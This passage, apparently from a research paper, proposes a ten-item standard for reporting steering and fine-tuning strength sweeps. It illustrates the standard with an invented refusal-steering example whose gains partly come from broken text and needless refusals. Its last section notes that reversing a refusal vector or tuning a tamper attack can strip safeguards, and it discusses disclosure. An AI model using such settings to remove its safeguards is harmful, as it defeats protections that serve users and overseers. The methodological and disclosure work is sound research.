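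Researchers can check a test of steering's side effects by running it at one extreme strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the next-token probabilities approach values that don't depend on the prompt as the strength grows. At a large enough strength, scores on any test whose answers depend on the prompt should therefore fall to chance. If they don't, the software may not be applying the vector, or the test may be unable to detect damage.

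It applies even better to defences against further training. An attacker with unlimited data and computing power could retrain the model from scratch, so a defence that survives every attack in a paper would still fail against a strong enough one.

Testing a method at higher strengths has limits. A method that steers only when a classifier detects harmful text may leave harmless text alone at any strength, so its capability scores need not fall. For ablation, values of λ above 1 test a different intervention. Every additive steering method fails if the strength is raised far enough, so failure at an extreme strength is not a criticism of the method. Users need to know how far that strength is from the operating point.

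### Ten items

The standard below combines existing requirements with new ones. "Proposed here" marks the parts that none of the checklists above ask for.

1. Every strength tried, with its units. Steering papers should give the relative strength η as well as α, and the layers and token positions. This exposes a curve that looks flat only because the grid is short. Older checklists ask for the range, and the relative units are proposed here.

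2. The origin of the range. A grid copied from work on another model can miss the strengths at which this one responds. Eimer and colleagues ask for the source of reused settings. Extending this to the range is proposed here.

3. The target effect and the side effects at every strength, with broken outputs counted separately. This exposes safety scores that rise because the text is falling apart. ACL Rolling Review asks for the results of a search, but the side effects at each strength are proposed here.

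4. The lowest strength at which a side effect exceeds a stated limit, or a sentence saying that the sweep found none. This exposes sweeps that stopped too early. It is proposed here and adapts the practice from attacks on classifiers.

5. The selection rule and the selection data. These reveal whether the researchers ignored side effects or tuned on their test questions. ACL Rolling Review asks for both, and NeurIPS wants an account of the selection in the paper or its supplement.

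6. Whether the chosen value lies at the edge of the grid. If it does, a better value may lie outside, as with most of the learning rates in the unlearning search by Chew and colleagues. General tuning guides recommend checking this, and reporting it is proposed here.

7. The width of the usable range, as its upper end divided by its lower end. This exposes a method that works only when somebody tunes it finely, and a ratio is the same in any unit proportional to the strength. The item is proposed here, but *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (2026) makes a related recommendation. After finding that settings could reverse the ranking of models, it advises papers to report how performance varies across all settings.

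8. The target effect and side effects at the operating point on held-out data. These expose a strength that won by luck. The requirement for separate test data comes from ACL Rolling Review and Eimer and colleagues, and its explicit extension to side effects is proposed here.

9. The tuning budget of every method in a comparison, including simple baselines such as prompting. This exposes a new method that won because it had more attempts. The item comes from Eimer and colleagues.

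10. Discarded runs, with the reason for leaving them out. These expose filters that remove failures, such as the completion rule in the personality experiment by Zai and colleagues. ACL Rolling Review asks for the results of unsuccessful searches.

If nobody would use a method at the strengths where it fails, researchers have good reason to concentrate most of the grid on a realistic range. Item 4 still applies, because the same strength can have a different effect in another setting. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5 7B away from refusal, reaching half the effect took little more than a third as much strength in the agent setting as in chat. A chat sweep would need to go to nearly three times the chosen strength to cover a change of that size. Researchers who don't test that far can still report and justify their range, and say that they don't know where failure begins.

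### The same result reported twice

Consider an invented paper that steers an 8-billion-parameter model towards refusing harmful requests. Its abstract might read:

"Our steering vector raises the safety rate on harmful requests from 62% to 94%, compared with 71% for a safety prompt, and lowers MMLU accuracy by only 0.8 points."

The safety rate is the share of responses that give no harmful help. The researchers tested relative strengths from 0 to 0.20 and chose 0.20 because it had the highest safety rate. The next table adds two higher strengths and the missing measurements. All figures are percentages except the MMLU loss, which is in points.

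| Relative strength η | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate | 62 | 68 | 77 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| Coherent refusals of harmful requests | 62 | 68 | 76 | 84 | 80 | 55 | 20 |
| Broken outputs on harmful requests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 42 | 79 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 31 | 44 | 38 |
| MMLU loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

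At the published strength, 14 of the 94 points come from broken text, and the model refuses almost a third of harmless requests. Suppose the researchers had set limits before the sweep: at most 2% broken outputs, 5 extra points of needless refusal and 1 point of MMLU loss. Suppose they had also required a gain of at least 10 points in coherent refusals. Their full report would look like this.

| Item | Report |
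|---|---|
| 1. Grid and units | η from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, at one layer, on every token after the prompt |
| 2. Origin of the range | Up to 0.20 from a paper on another model; 0.25 and 0.30 added to find the collapse |
| 3. Effects at every strength | The table above |
| 4. First failing strength | 0.15, with 4% broken outputs and 13 extra points of needless refusal |
| 5. Selection | Most coherent refusals within the limits, on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests; this picks 0.10 |
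| 6. Edge of the grid | No; the original choice of 0.20 was at the edge |
| 7. Usable range | About 0.075 to 0.105 by interpolation, a ratio of 1.4 |
| 8. Held-out result | On 400 new requests of each kind, coherent refusals rise from 61% to 73% and needless refusals from 4% to 8%; 1% of outputs are broken; MMLU loss on unused questions is 0.3 points |
| 9. Tuning budget | 10 settings for steering and 10 prompts; the best prompt refuses 75% of new harmful requests and 7% of new harmless ones |
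| 10. Discarded runs | A second vector that had no effect at any of four strengths, included in the 10 settings |

The vector still works, but it gains 12 points instead of 32. It appeared to beat prompting when compared with a single prompt, but when both methods have the same budget, they are 2 points apart, which is less than the standard error of either result. The usable range is also so narrow that if the vector acted 10% more strongly on an input, needless refusals could exceed the limit.

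Researchers could game such a report by choosing generous limits after seeing the results. Setting the limits before the sweep prevents this, and publishing every curve lets readers apply their own. Neither step helps if researchers measure only what their method doesn't damage. If MMLU were the only test of side effects in the example, the usable range would seem to extend to about 0.20, almost twice as far as it does. Papers should therefore include at least one test from another group and one that broken text can't pass.

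### A shorter version

A full sweep can take a lot of compute, particularly in fine-tuning. But items 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 mostly require researchers to write down what they have already done. Reporting the tuning budgets takes almost no extra work, though equalising them would take more.

For the remaining items, researchers with little computing power could test four strengths: zero, half the operating point, the operating point and double it. They would measure the target effect, broken outputs, needless refusals and one capability score at each strength, but use held-out data only for the unmodified model and the operating point. In the example, the strengths would be 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Halving the published strength lowers coherent refusals by only 4 points and needless refusals from 31% to 8%, so even this short test would change the verdict. However, it would miss the peak at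 0.15 and have too few points to measure the usable range or meet Pinto's rule for fitting a curve.

Researchers who fine-tune a model can test more than one strength without a separate training run for each. The number of training steps is itself a strength setting, so they can save the model halfway through training and test both that version and the final one. The halfway model isn't quite the same as one from a shorter run, because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the planned end. After unlearning, they can mix the original and final weights, as *UnlearningSoup* does, to test several strengths without more training.

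### Settings that break safeguards

Attackers could learn from some sweeps how to remove a model's safeguards. A vector that increases refusal often reduces it when its sign is reversed, and a study of tamper-resistant models may identify the learning rate that defeats them. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS asks for access to hyperparameters so that outsiders can scrutinise released work, but it also expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. These two expectations can conflict when a setting breaks a safeguard.

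Withholding the setting helps more when it is hard to find. Anyone who has the model's weights and the steering vector can generate text at a dozen strengths, so hiding the best one offers little protection. Withholding the vector would offer more, although attackers can build their own if the paper describes the method and the examples are easy to collect. When an attack requires training, each attempt takes more time and compute, so a published recipe saves an attacker more work.

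Authors can usually publish the curves, the units and the strength at which the safeguard fails while leaving out the vector and the harmful outputs. If the exact attack settings are dangerous, authors can first share them with the developer and reviewers, then publish only the range they tested and whether the defence failed within it.
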